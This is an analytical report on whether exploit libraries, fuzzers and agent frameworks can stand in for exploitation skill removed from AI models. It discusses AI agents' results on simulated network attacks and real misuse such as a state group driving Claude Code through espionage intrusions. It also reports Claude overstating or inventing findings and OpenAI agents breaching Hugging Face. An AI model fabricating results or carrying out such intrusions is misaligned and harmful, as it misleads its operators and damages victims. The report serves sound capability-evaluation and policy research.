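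For each model and mode, Lohrasbi and colleagues took the most successful run and had five other language models judge what had held it back. On the easier of two scenarios, with the expert's list, the judges mostly cited faulty commands, which a better tool interface could fix. When the models wrote their own lists, the judges cited poor planning in all four runs compared. A typical mistake was to assume that one account's password would work for another, then try it with several tools in turn.

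The expert's list did not always help. On the harder scenario, the judges found planning or recovery problems even when agents had it, and no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks. When the models wrote their own lists for this scenario, the judges mostly blamed faulty commands, the reverse of what they found on the easier scenario.

The judges also recorded whether an agent meaningfully changed its approach after a failure. In the easier scenario, they found no such change in 5 of 20 judgments with the expert's list, 15 of 20 when the model wrote the list, and all 20 in the fully independent mode. In the harder scenario, they found no such change in all 20 judgments, even with the expert's list. Each set of 20 consists of five judgments on each of only four runs, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Lohrasbi and colleagues had no human check on the judges and make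 no claim about causes.

In every setting, the judges also blamed the agent's surrounding software or the step that checked its results in at least 72% of judgments. For example, the checking step accepted that a program had worked because it had started. The same mistake can happen with an exploit framework, where an agent that misreads a failed exploit as a success will build the rest of its attack on a machine it doesn't control.

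The strongest models in the Canadian comparison were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, and later models have done much better on long attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the network has around 20 hosts in four sections.

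Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, centred on industrial control systems, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

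These results contradict the claim that long chains of steps remain hard even for better models, at least on undefended networks. AISI's simulations have no defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress at that limit. A larger budget may partly replace good planning, because the agent can explore more dead ends. AISI compared models and budgets but did not vary the toolchain, so its figures don't show how much the tools contributed.

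### A planner without exploitation skill

None of these teams tested a model whose developer had removed its exploitation skill. The closest comparison is with the small models that used Incalmo, which succeeded on most of the networks despite being weaker than the large models at everything, including planning. A large model that had lost only its exploitation skill would probably do at least as well with the same software, since for known flaws Incalmo leaves only the planning to the model.

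Incalmo might also reduce the disruption that exploit code and security tool output could cause in a model unlearned with RMU. Incalmo's planner mostly reads a structured list of machines, services and results, which looks less like the text the model was trained to forget. Nobody has tested this, and the list would still contain some security terms.

The outcome also depends on how narrow the removal is. Planning an attack requires knowing, for example, that a machine inside a network can reach services that an outsider can't. Singer and colleagues traced Incalmo's three failures to models that didn't seem to account for how scan results depend on where the scan is run. This is ordinary networking knowledge, and a developer who wants the model to help system administrators has good reason to keep it. If unlearning damaged it anyway, as the losses on ordinary computer security questions suggest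 it can, the exploit library could not fully make up for the damage.

Gaps in the library hurt a model without exploitation skill far more than a model with it. A long attack needs every step on its route to succeed, so even one missing exploit can greatly lower the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes a 32-step attack in 6 runs out of 10, and that every step is equally hard and independent of the others. It then succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time. Now suppose that four of the steps require an exploit, and that the model manages each of these only half the time after losing its exploitation skill. It would complete the attack in 0.984²⁸ × 0.5⁴, or about 4% of runs. If a library covered all four exploits as reliably as the original model did, the completion rate would return to 60%. If the library covered only three, the rate would be about 30%.

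In this example, removing exploitation skill nearly eliminates success on the long attack, although it affects only an eighth of the steps. A library that covers three of the four exploits brings success back to half its original rate. In a real attack, the steps are not independent, an agent can retry an exploit or look for a way around it, and most networks offer several routes. An attacker who wants to reach any one valuable machine, which is roughly how Singer and colleagues defined success, needs a library that covers only one complete route.

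When a flaw is public but Metasploit has no exploit for it, a model that still has its exploitation skill may be able to write one from the flaw's description, as Fang and colleagues' agent did. A model that has lost the skill has to find another route or wait for someone to publish an exploit.

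## Can tools replace the skill of finding flaws and writing new exploits?

An agent has to write its own exploit if nobody has published one, and it has to find the flaw first if that is unpublished too. Finding flaws is easier to hand over to software than writing exploits, because a computer can often check whether a suspected flaw is real. Writing an exploit takes a series of choices, and when the exploit fails, the agent may not learn which choice was wrong.

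### What the tools do and what they leave to the agent

Fuzzers work best with sanitisers. A sanitiser is extra code that a programmer builds into a test copy of a program to stop it as soon as it misuses memory and report where. An agent that suspects a flaw can write an input, run it and get a dependable answer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 flaws in Firefox this way, all of which proved real.

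The agent still has to decide which part of a program to test and write a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to that part. The inputs also have to get past the program's own checks, and random bytes almost never form, for example, a valid spreadsheet. Some flaws appear only under conditions that random inputs practically never meet. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that every fuzzer had missed for 16 years, because triggering it takes a single frame cut into 65,536 pieces and real video uses a handful. Sanitisers detect only certain kinds of error, mostly in memory, so they would miss a login page that accepts the wrong password.

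A static analyser reads source code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as text from a user ending up in a database command. It covers a large program quickly, but someone has to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

A crash found by a fuzzer is only a starting point for writing an exploit. Even with a debugger, the agent still has to decide what to aim for and how to get past the system's protections.

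In simple enough conditions, software can find flaws and write exploits without a language model. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the competing systems found, exploited and patched flaws by themselves, using fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead the program down a given path. The contest's programs were simplified, though, and ran on a contrived type of computer.

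Language models can now do part of the preparation that fuzzing requires. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), security researcher Niels Provos describes testing whether public models could find a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that Anthropic had credited to Claude Mythos Preview. He knew the code well because he had added it to OpenBSD in 1998. In the first run, the agent couldn't start OpenBSD in its test environment, so it only read the code. It identified the flaw but couldn't prove it. Then Opus 4.6, with some steering from Provos, wrote a fuzzer for the faulty function. Within seconds, the fuzzer narrowed the trigger to a difference of two numbers out of 4.3 billion. The model had to work out which function to isolate and how to run it alone, but the search itself was automatic.

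Provos then improved the workflow and ran it on current software. With GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, the workflow found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library without him steering it. A smaller open model could not run the workflow. He has withheld the names of the affected projects while their maintainers prepare fixes, so outsiders can't yet check these results.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

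The largest test of language models combined with conventional tools is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real open-source software. The systems could access approved language models but not the rest of the internet, so they couldn't look up solutions.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Older accounts give 77% and 61% because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 in a later analysis, *SoK*.

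Zhang, Park and colleagues also tested fuzzing alone in this analysis, running an ordinary fuzzer on the same software three times, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness.

| Planted flaws | Total | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the contestants' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| In C programs | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| In Java programs | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 63 | 34 | 22 |

The fuzzer did worse on Java programs because their inputs have to obey more rules and many of the planted flaws made the program hang or run out of memory. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of the flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Zhang, Park and colleagues credit most of this to language models, since only a few teams had improved their fuzzing in other ways. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they compared whole systems and did not rerun any with the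 language model switched off.

Six of the teams' systems had a model write short scripts that produced well-formed inputs for the fuzzer to vary. When the fuzzer got stuck at a check in the program, the model could read the code and construct an input that passed the check. Five systems had models pick out suspicious code, often using static analysers. Five had agents try to trigger a flaw directly, using program logs and sometimes a debugger. These systems gave their agents' failed attempts to the fuzzer, since a failed attempt may be only a few random changes away from causing a crash.

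Fuzzing and other computing also accounted for most of the spending. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The security company came second with a system that avoided the most expensive reasoning models and gave cheaper ones small, well-defined tasks. But the ranking is poor evidence for this approach, because most of the difference in scores came from how often the systems broke down.

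The systems did best when they had some idea of where to look. Of the 22 flaws beyond the fuzzer's reach, 15 were in tasks where the organisers pointed to a recent change in the code. The changes that came with planted flaws in these tasks were 163 to 1,407 lines long, in programs of up to 4.9 million lines. The systems did worst on flaws that required several cryptographic calculations in a row, where the models' small errors accumulated. They also missed flaws for mundane reasons. For example, only Trail of Bits' system correctly handled a flaw that needed a different sanitiser from the usual one.

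None of this measured exploitation skill. To prove a flaw, a system only had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing, and never had to use the crash to gain access.

### How much model does finding a flaw require?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, replied within two days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around the model is what matters, and that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis Anthropic had presented.

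Fort gave eight models the faulty function behind a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, along with some context. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw that Provos later studied was much harder. Only one of eight models explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third labeled the code secure.

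The prompts made both tasks easier. For OpenBSD, the prompt told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. After a reader pointed out that a model had also objected to the corrected FreeBSD code, Fort showed the corrected function to six models, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, they reported a flaw that was no longer there. The same six models had found the real flaw in all 18 runs, but a model that usually answers "vulnerable" would do that too. At these rates, if one function in 1,000 were faulty, the models would flag about 667 functions, 666 of them wrongly. The rate of false reports on ordinary code is probably lower, since the corrected function looks very much like the faulty one, but sorting the reports would still take a lot of work.

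Critics replied that choosing where to look is most of the work. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whole files with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw. Only one of the 40 runs on OpenBSD and two of the 40 on FreeBSD presented the right function as the main finding and explained part of the flaw.

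Semgrep concluded that none of the models could find these flaws without extremely revealing hints, but its own figures support Fort more than that conclusion does. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recognised the flaw in all eight runs. For this simpler flaw, pointing to the right function was a sufficient hint.

A program can also do much of the work of pointing a model to a flaw by having it check all the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model and has the same model review its own findings several times. Six models scanned the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the corrected file in only 1 of 18. Some of the models differed from those in the earlier test, but the repeated reviews seem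 to have removed most of the false alarms. The prompts were tuned to memory errors in C, so the scanner also contained some knowledge of what to look for.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He and his colleagues examined the top 30 or 40 with stronger coding assistants and found several real errors, including one in networking code that was about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious that error was. The scans cost less than $100 in total. The main work had shifted from choosing where to look to deciding which reports to believe. Fort's scanner never ran any code, so a sanitiser could presumably have helped sort real errors from false reports.

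Carlini and colleagues also relied on broad coverage when they used the far stronger Mythos Preview. The model rated each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and then separate agents each started from a different file. Searching OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost nearly $20,000.

How the software divides up the code can matter as much as which model reads it. Another company, Vidoc Security, had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 review files in chunks. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus 4.6 had missed the same flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. The samples are small and the set-ups differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a better workflow can turn a model that misses a flaw into one that usually finds it.

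Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in its outcome. AISLE's business depends on the system mattering more than the model. Semgrep sells code scanners and found that models do better when a scanner first narrows the search. Anthropic sells access to Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, written by a penetration tester, concludes that Fort's first study should not change anyone's view of Mythos, and notes that Fort never claimed to rediscover the OpenBSD flaw with his scanner.

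Once software has narrowed the search, a model needs to know little to find a flaw, and this matters more for capability removal than how strong Mythos is. A developer can't remove the ability to notice a missing length check without making the model a worse programmer. A model that has lost its hacking knowledge will therefore still be able to find simple flaws. It may miss subtle ones like OpenBSD's, though the models that missed that flaw still had their hacking knowledge.

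### Claude Opus 5 and the step from flaw to exploit

Fort's models only described how an exploit might work, and nobody tested those descriptions. Building a working exploit is harder, even with every tool available. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun of the same experiment. Tools did not make up for Opus 4.6's weakness at writing exploits, even though it was a strong programmer with no skill removed.

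Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and states in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5, its restricted model, at identifying flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them. The company switched off its safeguards for the tests, so refusals don't explain the difference.

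| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, average stages reached out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

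The OSS-Fuzz test is named after a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Anthropic gives the model one of about 830 ready-made fuzzing harnesses and asks it to find a flaw and take the exploit as far as it can. ExploitBench starts from 41 published flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Firefox test starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found.

Only the OSS-Fuzz results show that Opus 5 is nearly equal at finding flaws. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox results, but there the model starts with the crashes, so even partial control is a stage of exploitation rather than of finding flaws.

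A fourth test, ExploitGym, has 869 known flaws and gives the agent the source code and an input that triggers each flaw. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as far better than Opus 4.8 on this test and close to Mythos 5 when each attempt is limited to two hours. This fits poorly with the claim that Opus 5 is substantially behind at exploiting flaws, since ExploitGym tests only exploitation.

One possible explanation for the gap is that exploit writing is a separate skill, which a developer can leave out of training. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* presents the gap as deliberate. Anthropic's own wording is weaker. It describes leaving out targeted training, which is not the same as trying to prevent a skill. The Firefox figures give the idea some support. Once it had partial control, Mythos 5 finished the exploit in 221 of 225 attempts, while Opus 5 finished it in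 131 of 218 (60%). Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many general tests and beats it on some, so a difference in general ability doesn't obviously explain such a large gap at a single step.

The alternative explanation is that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 overall. A complete exploit takes several steps after the crash, and a small disadvantage at each step compounds. The OSS-Fuzz test has four grades above a simple crash. If Opus 5 were a quarter less likely than Mythos 5 to advance at each grade, it would complete 0.75⁴, or about 32%, as many exploits. That would mean about 4 exploits to Mythos 5's 13, which matches what Anthropic found. The counts are also small. Two equally able models would split 17 exploits at least this unevenly by chance about one time in 20.

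Overall strength also explains the improvement between generations. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on security tasks. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits either, and that the ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a lack of targeted training can't explain the difference between the two lines of models.

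Most of the evidence therefore favours overall strength as the explanation, although something specific to exploitation may account for part of the Firefox gap. The jump from Opus 4.8 matters more to a developer than the shortfall against Mythos 5, because it came even though security tasks were left out of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro also far outscored its predecessor despite filtering. To show that exploit writing is separable from ordinary programming skill, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the relevant material and find a large gap in exploitation but none in ordinary programming.

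The missing skill mattered little in attacks on AISI's simulated company networks. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an agent rarely needs to invent an exploit. AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 on them. The early Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack, in 8 of 10 attempts.

### Relearning by trial and error

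A model that programs well but lacks exploitation skill may be able to recover some of it through in-context learning while working on a single exploit. As it works, it collects observations about the target program, such as which input caused which crash and what the debugger displayed afterwards, and it can use them like a manual for that exact program. Provos's agents wrote their findings to a journal on disk, so each new agent could build on them after the previous one's working memory ran out.

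Feedback on each part of an exploit can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose an exploit depends on four choices with ten options each. If the agent learns only whether the whole exploit worked, it may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. If a debugger shows whether each choice was right before the agent makes the next one, it needs at most 40 attempts. Real exploits rarely divide this neatly, but the 16 stages in ExploitBench show that partial progress is often measurable.

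The agent has to know what counts as progress, however. A debugger displays thousands of values and doesn't mark the useful ones. Someone who understands exploitation knows that controlling a particular value brings them closer to running their own code, while a general programmer may see only a crash in an unusual place. Developers who remove exploitation skill are presumably removing this understanding, although an agent with a search engine could read about it. Without internet access, the agent would have to work out the intermediate goals from its general knowledge of how programs run. Opus 4.6 shows that good programming and a debugger don't guarantee success.

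A direct test of relearning would again compare two builds of one model, one trained with security data filtered out. Both would start from the same crashes, in flaws published after training ended, and have no internet access, so that finding flaws or looking up exploits wouldn't affect the result. In one condition the agent would learn only whether its exploit had worked, in another it would also have a sanitiser, and in a third a debugger as well. If relearning happens, the filtered build should start behind and catch up over many attempts, and sooner with richer feedback. If it levels off far below the other build even after hundreds of attempts, trial and error can't replace the skill.

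A weak agent that catches up may not have learned anything, because with enough attempts it would eventually succeed by luck. To check, the tester could erase the agent's memory after every attempt in half of the runs. If the success rate per attempt rises only when the agent keeps its memory, the agent is learning from feedback. If the rate stays flat in both groups, extra attempts only give the agent more chances.

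The tester should also read the agent's first message in each run, before it gets any feedback. If the filtered build immediately names the standard technique for that type of flaw, filtering did not remove that knowledge and the agent had nothing to relearn. The tester could also have the agent use its notes on a different program. Notes that help only with the original target are mostly facts about that target. If they also help with the new program, the agent has recovered some general exploitation skill, and an attacker could save the notes and give them to every later copy of the model.

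## What do real attackers gain from ready-made tools?

Human attackers have used ready-made exploitation tools for more than twenty years. Someone who can run an exploit but can't write one is in much the same position as a model that has lost the skill, so the history of these tools gives some idea of how much an exploit library would help such a model outside a laboratory. Beginners usually also lack the programming ability and general knowledge of computers that developers want a model to keep, so a model should get more out of the same tools.

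### From Metasploit to AutoSploit

The security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003 with 11 exploits. Before that, testers mostly collected exploits written by strangers and often had to repair the code to make it work. Metasploit gave all its exploits the same interface. Moore intended it for testers, but criminals could download it too.

Criminals also built a commercial equivalent, the exploit kit, which runs on a website the attacker controls. It examines each visitor's browser, picks an exploit that fits and installs the attacker's malware. Blackhole, the best-known kit, appeared in 2010 and cost about $1,500 a year to rent. Its customers only had to supply the malware and bring visitors to the site. The kit identified the target's software for them, the step at which Gioacchini and colleagues' unaided agent most often failed.

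Ready-made tools lose value when nobody updates them. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in October 2013, the updates stopped, and his customers had to move to other exploit kits. The exploit kit market later shrank as browser makers dropped Flash and Java, the plug-ins that kits mostly attacked.

In January 2018, someone calling himself Vector published AutoSploit, a short program that contained no AI. It took a search term, got a list of matching machines from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and ran Metasploit modules against them. Critics objected that it let people with no skill carry out mass attacks. Others replied that anyone who could write a small script could already do the same.

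AutoSploit showed that connecting a search for targets to an exploit library takes little code. No widely reported wave of break-ins followed, perhaps because the program didn't check whether a machine was vulnerable or plan what to do after getting in, both of which a language model can help with.

### Public exploit code and attacks

The best data on how much public code matters come from research on predicting attacks. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) introduced the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a published vulnerability. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which presents the third version, compared 192,035 published vulnerabilities with records from networks of attack sensors. The sensors detected attacks on 12,243 of them (6.4%) over six and a half years. About one in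 eight of the published vulnerabilities had public exploit code, and 1,905 had a Metasploit module.

Vulnerabilities with a Metasploit module were much more likely to be attacked. In December 2022 the sensors recorded attacks on 60.5% of them, compared with about 4% of all published vulnerabilities. But only 14.9% of the vulnerabilities attacked that month had a module, so attackers must have used exploits from elsewhere for the rest.

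This fifteenfold difference doesn't show that the modules caused the attacks. Metasploit's contributors tend to choose flaws in widely used software that give a lot of control, and attackers like these flaws for the same reasons. Contributors also write some modules after attacks have begun.

The sensors may exaggerate the link as well. They detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature, and public code makes signatures easier to write, so they could easily miss an attack that used a private exploit. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 vulnerabilities, 37 of which had a published detection rule for computer logs. For 33 of those 37, public Python exploit code appeared before the rule, by a median of 22 days.

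Raw exploit code seems to predict attacks less well than Metasploit modules do. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites Allodi and Massacci's earlier conclusion that code in Exploit-DB, a public archive, is a poor indicator of real attacks. Such code often only demonstrates that a flaw exists, while a Metasploit module is ready to use. The difference could reflect attackers' preference for finished tools, but it could also result from which flaws contributors choose to cover.

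In the more recent *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found dated evidence of a public exploit for 36.4%, but the true share is probably higher because many exploits leave no dated record. The security company VulnCheck (2026), which also counted commercial exploits, found that about a third of the vulnerabilities ransomware groups used in 2025 still had neither a public nor a commercial exploit in January 2026. So attackers regularly use exploits that aren't in any library.

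Some attacks also start too early for public code to explain them. Of the 884 vulnerabilities first seen exploited in 2025, attackers had used 28.96% on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at 23.43%. Not all of these vulnerabilities were unknown, since vendors had announced some of them before the CVE entry existed, as VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

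Public exploit code, where it exists, appears quickly. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* reports a median of 12 days between disclosure and public code for serious vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited flaws that have such code. The median time from a CVE entry to a place on VulnCheck's own list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 120 days to 80, but that is the time until someone recorded an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that about two thirds of their exploitation dates were only the dates of such listings, and that the attacks had sometimes begun years earlier. By another of VulnCheck's measures, attacks did not speed up. About 200 vulnerabilities made the list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which VulnCheck describes as in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

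*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to testing cause and effect. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Those firms then disclosed far more vulnerabilities. The number of their vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms, but the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

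Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. If so, extra exploit code adds little when attackers already have more than they can use. But the numbers are too small to settle this. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase, and attacks would not have doubled even if they had risen as fast as the code. Rapid7 (2026) reports a similar pattern: disclosures of serious flaws doubled in a year to 8,539 in the second quarter of 2026, while newly exploited vulnerabilities held steady at about 40.

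### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

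Human operators chose the targets and approved the start of exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, tested exploits, collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic says Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

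Anthropic states that the operation "relied overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", including network scanners, programs for attacking databases and password crackers. The group's own programming mainly connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol. Like HexStrike, the operation used a language model to choose among common tools.

In the example of the one-to-four-hour task, Claude researched the flaw and wrote the exploit itself, so this is weaker evidence that tools can replace skill than it first appears. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the successful break-ins used a finished exploit, how many used one written by Claude and how many needed only a stolen password. Without that breakdown, nobody can tell how a model without exploitation skill would have done.

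The report drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Outsiders could not check its account because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that let other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the real rate was a few per second. Some researchers quoted by the news site Ars Technica compared AI to Metasploit, a useful tool that in their view had not made attackers much more capable.

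The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of Claude's requests. Anthropic sees only activity on its own service, so any work the operators did elsewhere, including building the framework, would be hard to count. The figure also measures the amount of work rather than its difficulty, and a scanner already does a large amount of work in any attack.

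Claude's mistakes also limited the operation. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Good tools could catch some of these errors, since a login attempt quickly shows whether a password works.

### Attackers and their tools in 2026

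In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that the software around the model distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28).

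This supports the idea that tools can make up for an attacker's lack of skill, but Anthropic designed the score and chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail. The score also partly measures how much the model helped, so it can't be used to tell whether the attacks succeeded.

These attackers most often used Claude to develop malware and other attack tools (69% of the accounts). Most didn't have Claude run an attack, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. A model without exploitation skill could probably still do much of the development work, because malware doesn't need to contain an exploit.

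Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described several newer operations, this time with indicators of compromise. It reports that some attackers used public agent frameworks such as PentAGI, an open-source package that connects language models to penetration-testing tools, so they no longer had to build what GTG-1002 had built. The table separates events Anthropic reports from unconfirmed claims and findings.

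| Group | Tools connected to Claude | Reported as observed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Scanner for passwords and keys left in apps | Theft of more than a terabyte from a technology provider | Control of car chargers in customers' homes |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist | Open-source penetration-testing platform | Theft of about 26 gigabytes from one victim and of an AI company's access keys | – |
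| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist | Public agent framework and a custom scanner | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | – |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | Decompiler, which turns compiled programs into readable code | Access to the data of an education company and the systems of a retailer | More than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in one month |

Even the "observed" column is based on what Anthropic could see on its own service and what it learned from partners and victims, but it is much better evidence than attackers' boasts. The 2025 reports that criminals were using HexStrike against Citrix servers came largely from forum posts. The security company Check Point found posters claiming to have used the tool on newly disclosed flaws, but it didn't show that the attacks had worked as described.

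The ShinyHunters affiliates depended least on exploitation skill. Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys that scanners had found in places such as apps and public code. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a program to search for them. Claude then helped the affiliates understand unfamiliar systems and copy the data, work that mostly takes ordinary programming and administration skills.

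In two other cases, exploitation skill mattered more. The French-speaking activist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it against at least four sites. The flaw was previously undocumented, so no library could have supplied the exploit. GTG-10007 had agents read decompiled code, write exploits and test them on its own copies of security products until they worked. The decompiler supplied the code, but Claude still had to recognise the flaws and write the exploits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also used exploits that came from no library when they breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, through unknown vulnerabilities.

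Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. This is consistent with the attackers' use of new flaws, because a previously unknown flaw can be exploited in a familiar way. A model trained without hacking material could therefore have looked up most of the techniques, but not the new flaws.

None of the models used in these attacks is known to have had its exploitation skill removed. For the September cases, Anthropic names the model families (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) but not the versions. Opus 4.7, whose hacking ability Anthropic had tried to reduce, came out in April 2026, in the middle of the period covered. Some of the attackers may have used it, but the published cases don't show whether it helped them less than the other models did.

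## Is removing the skill still worthwhile when the tools are public?

Public tools make up for much of an agent's missing exploitation skill when someone has already published a working exploit, but for much less when nobody has. Removing the skill therefore has some value, though how much depends on who is attacking and what else they could use. A developer also has to compare removal with limiting who may use the model's skill and with limiting the tools.

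### What removal buys

The best argument for removal is that exploit libraries have gaps. VulnCheck found neither a public nor a commercial exploit for about a third of the vulnerabilities that ransomware groups used in 2025. Without a ready-made exploit, using one of these flaws takes exploitation skill. Removing that skill from the model would mainly slow down experts, who have it themselves, but it could stop novices, who depend on the model.

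Removal also means that attackers need more attempts for each success. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowers a model's chance of getting an exploit to work from 50% to 25% per attempt. If attempts are unlimited, the attacker needs four on average instead of two, and pays for the extra computing. But if every failure carries a 20% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out, the chance of getting in before that happens drops from 83% to about 63%. So removal is worth more where someone is watching the network. Attackers can avoid much of this risk by practising on their own copy of the software, as the Chinese-speaking spies in Anthropic's September report did with security products, but that takes some expertise and doesn't work for systems they can't copy.

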